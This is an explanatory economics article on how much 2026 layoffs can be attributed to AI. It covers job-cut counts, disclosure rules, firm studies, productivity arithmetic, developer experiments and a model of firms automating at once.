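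This drop also makes AI's share look larger. If employers had announced as many cuts as in 2025, the same 142,393 cuts attributed to AI would be 12% of the total instead of 21%.

The table combines Blumenfeld's figures with those in Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*, CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Some rows show differences between cumulative totals.

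| Period in 2026 | All announced cuts | AI-attributed cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 156,742 | 12,304 | 8% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August–September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

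### Why the count swings

The count of job cuts attributed to AI swings because it depends on a few large announcements and on the words employers choose to explain their cuts. Its fall in August and rise in November do not reflect similar changes in AI's ability to do office work.

Challenger's researchers count job cuts using public statements and government filings, according to HR Dive, a trade publication on human resources. They count a cut when an employer announces it, even if the jobs will disappear years later. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, advises caution with the data partly because the count doesn't separate near-term layoffs from later ones.

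Challenger probably counted most or all of Procter & Gamble's worldwide four-year plan to cut jobs in one month and one state. P&G's target works out at 10,400 to 15,600 jobs across 35 countries by 2030. In November, consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, had 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If Challenger attributed the whole plan to AI, P&G alone accounted for between half and three-quarters of November's AI-attributed cuts. Spread evenly over four years, the plan would add only 217 to 325 cuts a month.

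The counts depend just as much on how employers word their announcements. In the first half of 2025, employers attributed 75 cuts to AI and about 20,000 to technology more broadly. Andy Challenger suspected that the phrase "technological update", which companies were using more often, hid some AI cuts. The AI count reached 54,836 by the end of the year, so nearly all of it came in the second half. The monthly count fell from 6,280 in November, by Blumenfeld's figures, to 142 in December. A few large employers could produce swings like these by changing how they describe their plans.

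### AI cuts next to all layoffs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.6 million layoffs and discharges in September 2026. The AI-attributed cuts Challenger counts average about 12,900 a month, or 0.8% of that number, and the May record Blumenfeld reports equals 2.4%. Announced cuts for all reasons average 63,000 a month, or 4%.

The two sources measure different things. The official figure comes from a survey of employers of all sizes and includes people dismissed for poor performance or at the end of a seasonal job. Challenger counts planned job cuts, mostly at employers large enough to attract attention, and some of those cuts never become layoffs. P&G, for example, could meet its target through attrition, and its cuts would then not appear in the official layoff figure.

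Unemployment was 4.1% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the data do not show AI replacing workers in large numbers. Her reading is fair, but low unemployment doesn't rule out an effect from AI, because people who lose one job may quickly find another.

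Hiring plans offer little reassurance either. They rose 36% in 2026, to 678,188, but about 72% of those jobs were seasonal.

### Why employers name AI

Companies usually have several reasons for cutting staff. Challenger seems to list each cut under only one, since its monthly figures for different reasons can be added together without counting a job twice. Challenger attributed the technology sector's 2025 cuts to AI combined with earlier overhiring, but a count that lists one reason per cut can't show how much each contributed.

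Employers have a motive to blame job cuts on AI rather than falling sales, because AI suggests to investors that a company is ahead of its rivals, not in trouble. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that in many announcements blaming AI, companies actually say they expect AI to cover the work. "They're just hoping," he said, and they say it because they think investors want to hear it. He compared this with an earlier period when share prices rose on news of layoffs, until investors realised that some companies never carried them out.

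Linking a company to AI can raise its share price, which gives executives a motive to cite AI when they cut jobs. In an extreme example, shares in the sneaker company Allbirds rose about 600% after it announced a move into AI, CBS News reported. Allbirds was changing its business, not explaining a layoff, but other executives will have noticed the reaction. Block's shares also rose after it cited AI for its job cuts, although it reported strong results the same evening. Companies that sell AI, such as Salesforce, have a further motive, since saying that their own product replaced staff also advertises it.

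Cappelli's point suggests that a job-cut announcement is better evidence of AI's role when the company names the work that AI already does and gives a figure for it, such as the number of support cases that staff no longer handle. A company announcing almost any cut could say that AI will let it work differently.

### New York's unused checkbox

Employers also have reasons not to mention AI when they report job cuts. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* points to the harm to a company's reputation if it says it is replacing people with software.

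New York requires larger employers to notify the state before a mass layoff. Since March 2025, the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and employers that tick it must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none blamed AI or automation (The National Law Review, 2026). Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, wrote in December that no notice had cited AI "in the year since" the change. It is unclear whether that statement covers notices filed since the spring.

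The result conflicts less with Challenger's count than it seems to. Even if every company answered honestly, zero out of 160 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%. AI accounted for less than 5% of announced cuts nationally in the first eleven months of 2025, and a few large companies may have announced most of those. Zero would be much harder to explain for spring 2026, when employers nationally named AI as the reason for a quarter or more of their cuts.

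The notices also miss many job losses. According to SHRM, a professional body for human resources staff, an employer with 50 or more full-time staff has to file only if it lays off at least 25 people who make up a third of the staff at one site, or 250 people in total. An employer could lay off 150 people from an office of 600 without filing a notice. Employers also never have to file when they shrink through attrition or leave jobs unfilled.

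Other states are asking similar questions. Connecticut's rule took effect in October 2026, and California's will follow in July 2027. California's law requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, but leaves the size thresholds and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). California will also publish quarterly totals, but these will depend on what employers choose to report. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, says "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

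### Headcount and productivity at S&P 500 firms

Company accounts let researchers compare firms without relying on anyone's explanation for a layoff. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, studied 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025. They had an AI model read the passages about AI in each annual filing and score the company's adoption from 1 (no sign of use) to 5 (AI embedded throughout the business). In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and 10% scored 4.

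Yu and colleagues then compared each company with itself in other years, allowing for changes that affected all companies in a given year. The table converts their estimates from logarithms into percentages. Each figure is the difference from a score of 1.

| Adoption score | Headcount, technology firms | Headcount, other firms | Revenue per employee, technology firms | Revenue per employee, other firms |
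|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (exploring) | +8% | −6% | −7% | −4% |
| 3 (pilot) | +11% | −2% | −9% | −4% |
| 4 (in production) | +28% | −6% | −7% | −1% |
| 5 (deeply integrated) | +44% | +22% | −7% | 0% |

Yu and colleagues state that their results are only correlations, and they reject the interpretation of the bottom row that AI leads companies to hire many more people without making them more productive. They think it is more likely that larger companies adopt AI earlier, because they have more data and can spread the cost over more sales. The method compares each company with itself over time. This removes permanent differences in size and leaves the explanation that companies tend to adopt AI as they grow. A technology firm with 44% more staff and 7% less revenue per employee has about 34% more total revenue.

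The productivity estimate for deeply integrated firms outside technology covers only 19 companies. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% lower revenue per employee to 8% higher, so a useful gain is still possible. Revenue per employee also depends on prices. If each worker produces 25% more and the company lowers its prices by 20%, revenue per employee doesn't change.

The data also stop in 2025, before the cuts at Block and Meta. AI adopters in the S&P 500 data appear to be expanding, but the Copilot study found lower hiring at firms that adopted the tool. Part of that difference comes from the method, since the Copilot study used the dates of contract reviews to separate cause from correlation.

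### What executives report

Executives can compare their companies before and after AI, but they have to guess what would have happened without it. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov and co-authors, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% reported no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average and reduce employment by 0.7%.

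If output stayed the same, a 1.4% productivity gain would remove about 1.4% of jobs. These executives therefore expect about half of the gain to go into extra production, which is close to what the American executives surveyed by Barrero and colleagues expected.

The answers about the past are probably more reliable than the forecasts, but they can miss slower hiring. An executive who hired fewer programmers in 2023 could easily have blamed interest rates, even if a coding assistant was part of the reason.

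By contrast, about 80% of the 350 executives Gartner surveyed had cut staff. Only 19.8% of US firms used AI for any purpose in late April 2026, according to census figures cited by Yu and colleagues, so if AI prompted those cuts, Gartner's sample can't be representative of US firms.

Gartner also found no correlation between staff cuts and returns. That doesn't prove that cuts have no effect on returns. Some companies may have cut staff too recently to see the savings, and others may have cut because business was poor, which would lower their returns regardless of AI's effect. Still, the survey doesn't support the expectation that job cuts will make AI spending pay off.

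### What a finding of no effect can exclude

Economists often test for job losses by comparing occupations that AI could affect heavily with occupations it could affect little. Many of these studies produce a null result, an estimate that does not differ reliably from zero. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) calculate how large the job losses could be and still be consistent with such results.

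Employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. In the period used for the main comparison, the reported savings came to about 36 minutes for every 100 minutes of use.

Meng and Chen then suppose that employers turn all the saved time into lower employment, a case they call full conversion. In that case, employment would fall by about 0.36% for each 1% of work time spent using AI. If the data ruled out a fall that large, the null result would show that employers had used at least some of the saved time in other ways.

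The data do not rule it out. Meng and Chen used the government's monthly household survey to re-estimate two published comparisons, one designed by Yale's Budget Lab and the other by the economist Bharat Chandar.

| Comparison | Change in employment in exposed occupations, relative to others (95% interval) | Largest fall the data allow, per 1% of work time with AI | Fall under full conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
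| Budget Lab design | −4.9% to +7.9% | 0.39% | 0.36% |
| Chandar design | −4.8% to +6.5% | 0.45% | 0.35% |

In the Budget Lab comparison, the figures imply that people in exposed occupations spend about 13 percentage points more of their work time using AI than people in the comparison group. If employers turned all of the resulting productivity gain into staff cuts, relative employment in the exposed occupations would fall by roughly 4.5%, which is just inside the interval, so the data don't exclude it. If every hour of AI use removed an hour of employment, it would fall by about 12%, which the data do exclude as long as the paper's other assumptions hold.

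The central estimate in the Budget Lab comparison is a relative rise of 1.3% in exposed occupations, with an interval too wide to distinguish a small gain from a moderate loss. The result doesn't exclude full conversion, but that is not evidence that full conversion happened.

The margin is so narrow that technical choices can change the answer. One version of the Budget Lab comparison, which removes an earlier employment trend, at first appeared to rule out full conversion. It no longer did so after Meng and Chen increased the number of random draws in their simulation from 499 to almost two million.

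A larger uncertainty comes from the calculation's assumption that AI hours rise in proportion to an occupation's measured exposure. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, hours rose only about a quarter as steeply as assumed (a slope of 0.23, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.56). Meng and Chen warn that broad groups can't establish how AI hours vary with exposure across detailed occupations. But if the same slope held there, the difference in AI use would shrink from 13 points to 3, and full conversion would lower relative employment by only about 1%, too small a change for the household survey to detect.

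In a separate comparison of 686 occupations, the standard error would have to fall by 51% to 64% before the result could exclude full conversion. A reduction that large usually requires four to eight times as much data.

An average can also hide losses in one age group. Meng and Chen report that in August 2026 Brynjolfsson and his co-authors raised their estimate of job losses among workers aged 22 to 25 to 19%. If this group holds a tenth of the jobs in exposed occupations, that loss would reduce total employment there by only about 2%, well within the intervals above. The estimate shrinks once the researchers account for education, and part of the decline came before generative AI. Young workers also saw similar declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, so AI may explain only part of the recent one.

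### How large cuts fit with small averages

The United States has roughly 160 million jobs. If AI caused every cut that employers attributed to it in 2026, and all of those jobs were in the United States, the loss would be less than 0.1% of employment. If employers turned all the time workers save into job cuts, the loss would be 1.4% to 2.2%, or about 2.2 million to 3.5 million jobs. That loss would be 16 to 25 times Challenger's count, but it might still be undetectable in current data.

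Large cuts at a few firms have little effect on average employment across many firms. If two of 100 equal-sized firms each cut 40% of their staff and the rest change nothing, average employment falls by 0.8%, and 98% of executives can truthfully report no effect. The two firms that cut staff are also the only ones likely to be in the news.

Some people who leave find similar work elsewhere. If a programmer leaves Block and joins an insurer, Challenger counts a lost job, but the number of employed programmers stays the same. AI also probably does not explain all of Block's cut.

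Job-cut counts can just as easily understate AI's effect on employment. If a thousand firms each hire ten fewer graduates because of AI, 10,000 people miss out on jobs, but Challenger's count doesn't change because no firm announced a cut.

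## When a productivity gain does not shrink the team

Most executives in the survey by Yotzov and co-authors reported that AI had no effect on employment, and they may be right even where staff work faster. Time saved at one step can be lost at the next, customers may buy more of a product that has become cheaper, and some gains are smaller than they look. A company may also have good reason to delay cuts, although it can lose money to competitors while it waits.

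### How much one faster step adds

Suppose AI speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor *m* and leaves the rest unchanged. A job that took one hour now takes 1 − *s* hours for the unchanged part and *s*/*m* hours for the faster part. Output per hour is the inverse of that time, so the productivity gain is:

*g* = 1/(1 − *s* + *s*/*m*) − 1

Under Amdahl's law, from computer science, the gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by that part's share of the total time. Dubach (2026) applies the law to software development and estimates that writing code is 25% to 35% of the work. If the share is 30% and AI doubles the speed of coding, a one-hour job takes 0.85 hours, a productivity gain of about 18%. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the job would take 0.7 hours, so the gain could not exceed 43%. The same output that took ten engineers would then need 8.5 in the first case and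 seven in the second.

The cost of AI offsets part of this gain. If *k* is 10%, engineers have to write code about 1.4 times as fast just to cover the cost of the tokens.

The result depends heavily on what counts as coding. Raymond and Dillon's 47% for software engineers includes testing, explaining and correcting code. If AI doubled the speed of all that work, overall productivity would rise 31%.

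Faster coding can also slow down other steps. In *AI agents are great at writing new code*, Hale (2026) names code review as the next bottleneck. Suppose a feature takes 100 hours: 30 for coding, 15 for review and 55 for everything else. AI cuts coding to 15 hours, but review rises to 20 hours because reviewers know the AI's code less well than a colleague's. The feature now takes 90 hours, so productivity rises by 11% instead of the 18% it would have gained if review time had stayed the same. If review took 30 hours, there would be no gain.

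The formula assumes that people can move between steps. Suppose instead that three of ten staff only write code, and the other seven, who review, test and plan, have no spare time. Doubling the speed of coding then adds nothing to output, but the company needs only one and a half programmers instead of three. So a bottleneck protects the jobs of people who work at it and puts the jobs of those who work before it at greater risk.

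Product decisions can also limit output. A team that can choose, launch and evaluate only four features a quarter gains little from engineers who can build eight. If a company needs two weeks of customer data to judge a change, neither more staff nor a faster model will shorten that wait.

### When agents take over review and planning

A bottleneck lasts only until AI can do the work there. Uber already uses an agent for code review. The table divides the same 100 hours into more steps and shows a hypothetical case in which AI makes one step after another five times as fast, counting the time people spend checking its work.

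| Steps that AI speeds up fivefold | Hours per feature | Productivity gain | Team needed for the same output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | none | 10 |
| Coding (30 hours) | 76 | 32% | 7.6 |
| Also review (15 hours) | 64 | 56% | 6.4 |
| Also testing (20 hours) | 48 | 108% | 4.8 |
| Also product decisions and planning (20 hours) | 32 | 213% | 3.2 |

Testing and planning each save 16 hours, but testing adds 52 percentage points to the gain and planning adds 105, because the same saving is a larger share of the time that remains. A company that has seen only modest gains from coding assistants could therefore see much larger ones within a few model releases.

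AI companies are probably closest to this point. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which product decisions rarely have. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents handle increasingly complex work while people still set research priorities, judge the results and decide which systems to release.

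### When lower prices create more work

Even without a bottleneck, a company may keep its staff because it sells more. Assume that labour and AI are its only costs and that it passes all savings on to customers. Its price then changes by the same factor as its unit cost, (1 + *k*)/(1 + *g*). If the price elasticity of demand is *e* at every price, the quantity sold changes by the inverse of that factor raised to the power *e*:

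((1 + *g*)/(1 + *k*))^*e*

Each worker now produces 1 + *g* times as much. Dividing the quantity by 1 + *g* gives the factor by which headcount changes:

(1 + *g*)^(*e* − 1) × (1 + *k*)^(−*e*)

If AI is free, *k* is zero and headcount grows whenever *e* is greater than 1. With a productivity gain *g* of 25% and an AI cost *k* of 10%, *e* has to exceed about 1.75. This is because the company needs to sell 25% more to keep everyone busy, but after paying for AI it can cut prices by only 12%, compared with 20% if AI were free.

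| Price elasticity (*e*) | Team of ten if AI is free | Team of ten if *k* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| 1.75 | 11.8 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 11.7 |

Two of these rows give the same team sizes as the basic arithmetic. If *e* is 0, customers buy the same amount at any price, which is the fixed-output case. If *e* is 1, they spend the same total at any price, which gives the company a fixed budget.

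Most companies have other costs, such as rent, materials and marketing, which make the team less likely to grow. If labour and AI are only 40% of total costs, the 12% saving lowers the price by under 5%, and *e* would have to be about 4.5 to keep all ten jobs. A company that keeps the saving as profit doesn't lower its price, so it gets no extra sales and needs eight people.

A company that lowers its price can take customers from its rivals, so a single company's sales usually respond more to price than a whole industry's do. The company may then keep all its staff, or hire more, while its rivals lose theirs. Overall employment depends more on how much the industry's sales respond to price than on how much any one company's do.

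### Textiles, steel and cars

Industries have both added and cut jobs as their productivity rose. The economist James Bessen studied American textiles, steel and car manufacturing over two centuries. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, he finds that all three had strong job growth during decades of very fast productivity growth. In his summary of the research, he writes that cotton and steel jobs grew rapidly alongside automation for a century or more, before further automation brought sharp losses.

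Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, attributes the reversal to demand that was highly elastic at first and later became less so. When cloth is expensive, most people own few clothes and buy many more as the price falls. Once they have enough, another price cut sells little extra cloth, so each gain in productivity removes jobs. In the formula, a 25% productivity gain from free technology raises employment by 25% when *e* is 2 but lowers it by 11% when *e* is 0.5. Technology can therefore improve at a steady rate for generations while its effect shifts from adding jobs to removing them.

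Whether AI follows the early or the late pattern probably depends on the product. Demand could well be elastic for software, but it is unlikely to be for insurance claims processing. Bessen's cases also offer limited comfort to current workers, since he warns that workers may have to make disruptive moves to new industries and learn new skills.

### Time saved, code written and useful output

These calculations need a reliable value for *g*, but companies often measure something else, such as how much time staff say they saved or how much code they produced. Both can rise much faster than useful output.

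#### Developer experiments

In early 2025, METR tested time savings directly. It had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR's latest update on these experiments (2026) reports late-2025 results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. An 18% saving would let a developer finish about 22% more tasks in the same time. Neither result differs reliably from zero, since both intervals extend to 9% more time.

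METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks the results probably understate how much AI helps. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

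*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the experiment's data and estimated a time saving of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who benefited most. A manager who applies one average to a whole team could therefore misjudge most of its members. The developers used tools from 2025, and today's agents are considerably better.

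#### Speed and value

People can finish tasks much faster without producing much more of value. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median answers to the three questions about value showed increases of only 1.4 to 2 times. AI makes some low-value tasks so quick that people start doing them. A researcher who builds a dashboard in one hour instead of ten works ten times as fast, but the team may not have wanted the dashboard enough to put even two hours into it.

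If output stays fixed, a company could cut 67% of its staff if productivity tripled, but only 29% if it rose to 1.4 times its previous level. The 1.4 figure may be too high because it relies on respondents' own estimates. The respondents were a convenience sample, and METR's own employees, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains in value.

#### Code at Anthropic and Google

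The amount of code produced has risen faster than any other measure. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October. Code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. If engineers were really that much more productive and output stayed fixed, Anthropic would need only about 2% of them. In practice, the engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing.

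Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, had tried to convert an earlier figure into useful work. In the second quarter, Anthropic's contributors produced eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding was half of a researcher's work and each needed a fixed amount of other work to go with it, code could at most have doubled. Kwa (2026) therefore allows researchers to use cheap code in place of other work, for example by running an extra experiment instead of debating whether it is worthwhile. In his simplest model, research output rises by the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of the work:

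8^0.5 = 2.83

An eightfold rise in code thus becomes a gain of about 2.8 times, and Kwa's central guess is 2.5. He stresses that colleagues disagree with his assumptions. AI may write more lines to do the same thing, and people may produce code that is barely useful. A rough estimate from METR's 2025 trial is that AI's code is 1.83 times as long as a person's for the same function. If so, a version of Kwa's model that separates routine from critical code gives a gain of only 1.8 to 2.1 times.

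METR's later assessment is broadly in line with this. Lorica reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the figure. The pace of progress also depends on computing power, so it doesn't measure output per engineer, but a doubling is still far smaller than a 45-fold increase.

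In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research, although AI had automated parts of it. According to Decrypt, AI wrote most of Google's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. On November 29, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The lab may have sped up since the report, or the two statements may use different standards. Either way, the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how many people a company needs.

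#### Time savings across the economy

Surveys of the whole workforce show small but growing time savings. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that people who used generative AI saved 5.4% of their working hours. Most people hadn't used it in the week the survey covered, so the saving suggested a productivity gain of 1.1% for the whole workforce. The FRED Blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reports that use at work, hours assisted by AI and time saved have all trended upwards since then in the same economists' quarterly survey.

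Larger gains haven't yet appeared in official productivity figures. Allwork.Space's *AI May Be Erasing The Value Of Its Own Productivity Gains* (2026) describes St. Louis Fed research on nearly 490,000 corporate earnings calls, which raises the possibility that some gains will never appear there. Fortune (2026) reports that the Kansas City Fed found the recent rise in productivity in only a small set of industries, and that new technology has typically taken 20 to 30 years to spread through the economy.

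Saving time does not always increase measured output. An employee who finishes a report an hour early may start another task, check the report more carefully or take a longer break, and only the new task adds to measured output. Even then, if ten people each save 5% of their time, the total is half of one person's time, and the company can cut a job only if managers can rearrange the work so that nine people can cover it.

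### Cuts are harder to reverse than AI spending

Rehiring an engineer takes much longer than cancelling an AI subscription, and the best engineers a company dismissed may have found other jobs. The figures behind a decision to cut staff also keep changing, as Uber's falling unit costs show.

Suppose a company thinks it can manage with eight engineers instead of ten. Keeping the other two for six months costs $220,000, which is wasted if the company turns out not to need them. If it dismisses them and does need them, it pays $300,000 for severance, recruitment and training, or $150,000 each, not far above the $124,000 per job in Block's restructuring charges. On these figures, waiting costs less on average if the chance of needing the two engineers is above about 42%. This assumes the pay saved in the meantime equals the value of the missing work.

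If *p* is the chance that the company still needs them, waiting is cheaper when:

*p* × $300,000 > (1 − *p*) × $220,000

This holds when *p* is above 42%. If the company can learn the answer in three months, waiting costs at most $110,000 and makes sense when *p* is above 27%. A short trial with good measurement is therefore worth paying for even when managers are fairly confident about the cut. Such a trial would have helped the support departments that had to hire people again.

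Departing staff also take knowledge with them. An engineer may know why a payment system handles one country differently or which old program fails at the end of each quarter. An AI agent can read the code, but it can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down. The company often notices the loss only when something breaks, after it has reported the saving.

A hiring freeze avoids most of these costs at first but can leave a shortage of senior staff later. Suppose a company has 100 senior engineers and loses 10% of them each year. It hires 20 juniors a year, and half of them stay and become senior after five years, which replaces the ten who leave. If it then hires 40% fewer juniors, the estimated effect of Copilot on junior software engineers, only six will become senior each year, starting five years after the cut. After another five years, the company will have about 84 senior engineers.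 It can recruit from outside, but it will be competing for the same people as any other companies that made the same choice.

The company may not need those 16 engineers, because a 20% productivity gain among the other 84 would make up for them. If agents learn over those ten years to do much of what senior engineers do, training more juniors would have been a bigger mistake than training fewer. No company can know whether that will happen when it decides how many juniors to hire this year.

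Waiting also costs money if competitors don't wait. Suppose a rival gets the full 25% gain, cuts its team to eight and lowers its prices by 12%. A company that keeps ten engineers, produces the same amount as before and matches those prices loses $240,000 a year on work that used to break even. It could use AI to produce more instead, but it would need customers for the extra output. If the rival has mistaken more code for more useful work, though, it won't be able to keep its prices that low.

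### When every company cuts at once

A staff cut that makes sense for one company can hurt the companies that sell to its former employees. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry in which identical firms choose how much of their workforce to replace. Each firm keeps all the savings from its own cuts, but every firm loses sales when laid-off workers have less to spend.

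This example applies the proportions from one of the economists' illustrations to a worker who earns $100,000. AI can do the job for $30,000, which saves the firm $70,000. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through new work or benefits, so the worker's income falls by $70,000. The worker used to spend half of all income on the industry's products, so the industry's sales fall by $35,000. If there are seven firms, the one that made the cut loses $5,000 in sales and its rivals together lose $30,000.

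Replacing workers also gets more expensive as a firm replaces more of them. In the illustration, the cost of fitting AI into the business is almost nothing for the first job and rises by $1,000 for each further 1% of jobs. A firm that counts only its own lost sales gains $65,000 per job before this cost, so it stops after replacing 65% of its jobs. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full $35,000 in lost sales per job and stop at 35%.

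| | Firms decide separately | Firms decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs replaced | 65% | 35% |
| Fall in workers' total income | 46% | 25% |
| Extra profit per original job | $1,625 | $6,125 |

Workers and owners both do worse when the firms decide separately. In a harsher version, AI saves only $20,000 per job and costs nothing to integrate. Each firm still replaces all its workers, because the $20,000 saving exceeds its $5,000 share of the lost sales. All the firms end up $15,000 per job worse off than if none had replaced anyone. A firm that foresees this can't prevent it by holding back, because its rivals would still replace their workers.

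Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the problem. In the example, the tax would be $30,000 per job, the part of the loss that falls on rivals. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would not change how many jobs firms replace, because neither changes whether a firm gains by replacing one more. Retraining helps if it leads displaced workers to better-paid jobs.

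The result depends on several assumptions. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the problem disappears if there is only one firm or if displaced workers recover all their lost income. If those workers move to better-paid jobs, firms automate too little rather than too much. The basic model also holds wages and output fixed and assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. When the economists relax these assumptions, they report that the problem becomes smaller in some cases but does not go away.

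A bigger weakness is the assumption that workers spend half their income on their own industry's products. A programmer whom Block lays off probably spent very little on services from Block or its competitors. If the share were 2%, each lost job would cost the industry $1,400 in sales, and the seven firms would replace only about one percentage point more of their jobs than they would if they decided together. A high share is more realistic for the economy as a whole, but at that scale the owners' spending matters much more. Money that Meta saves on salaries and spends on data centres becomes income for builders and chipmakers. The model also leaves out the central bank, which can lower interest rates when spending falls.

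Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Block and Salesforce as signs that firms are already in this race, but AI probably accounts for only part of the cuts at either company. Even if AI caused all the cuts attributed to it this year, they would be too few to reduce national spending noticeably. The argument would be stronger if companies across many industries made cuts on the scale of Block's within a few years, faster than people could find comparable work.
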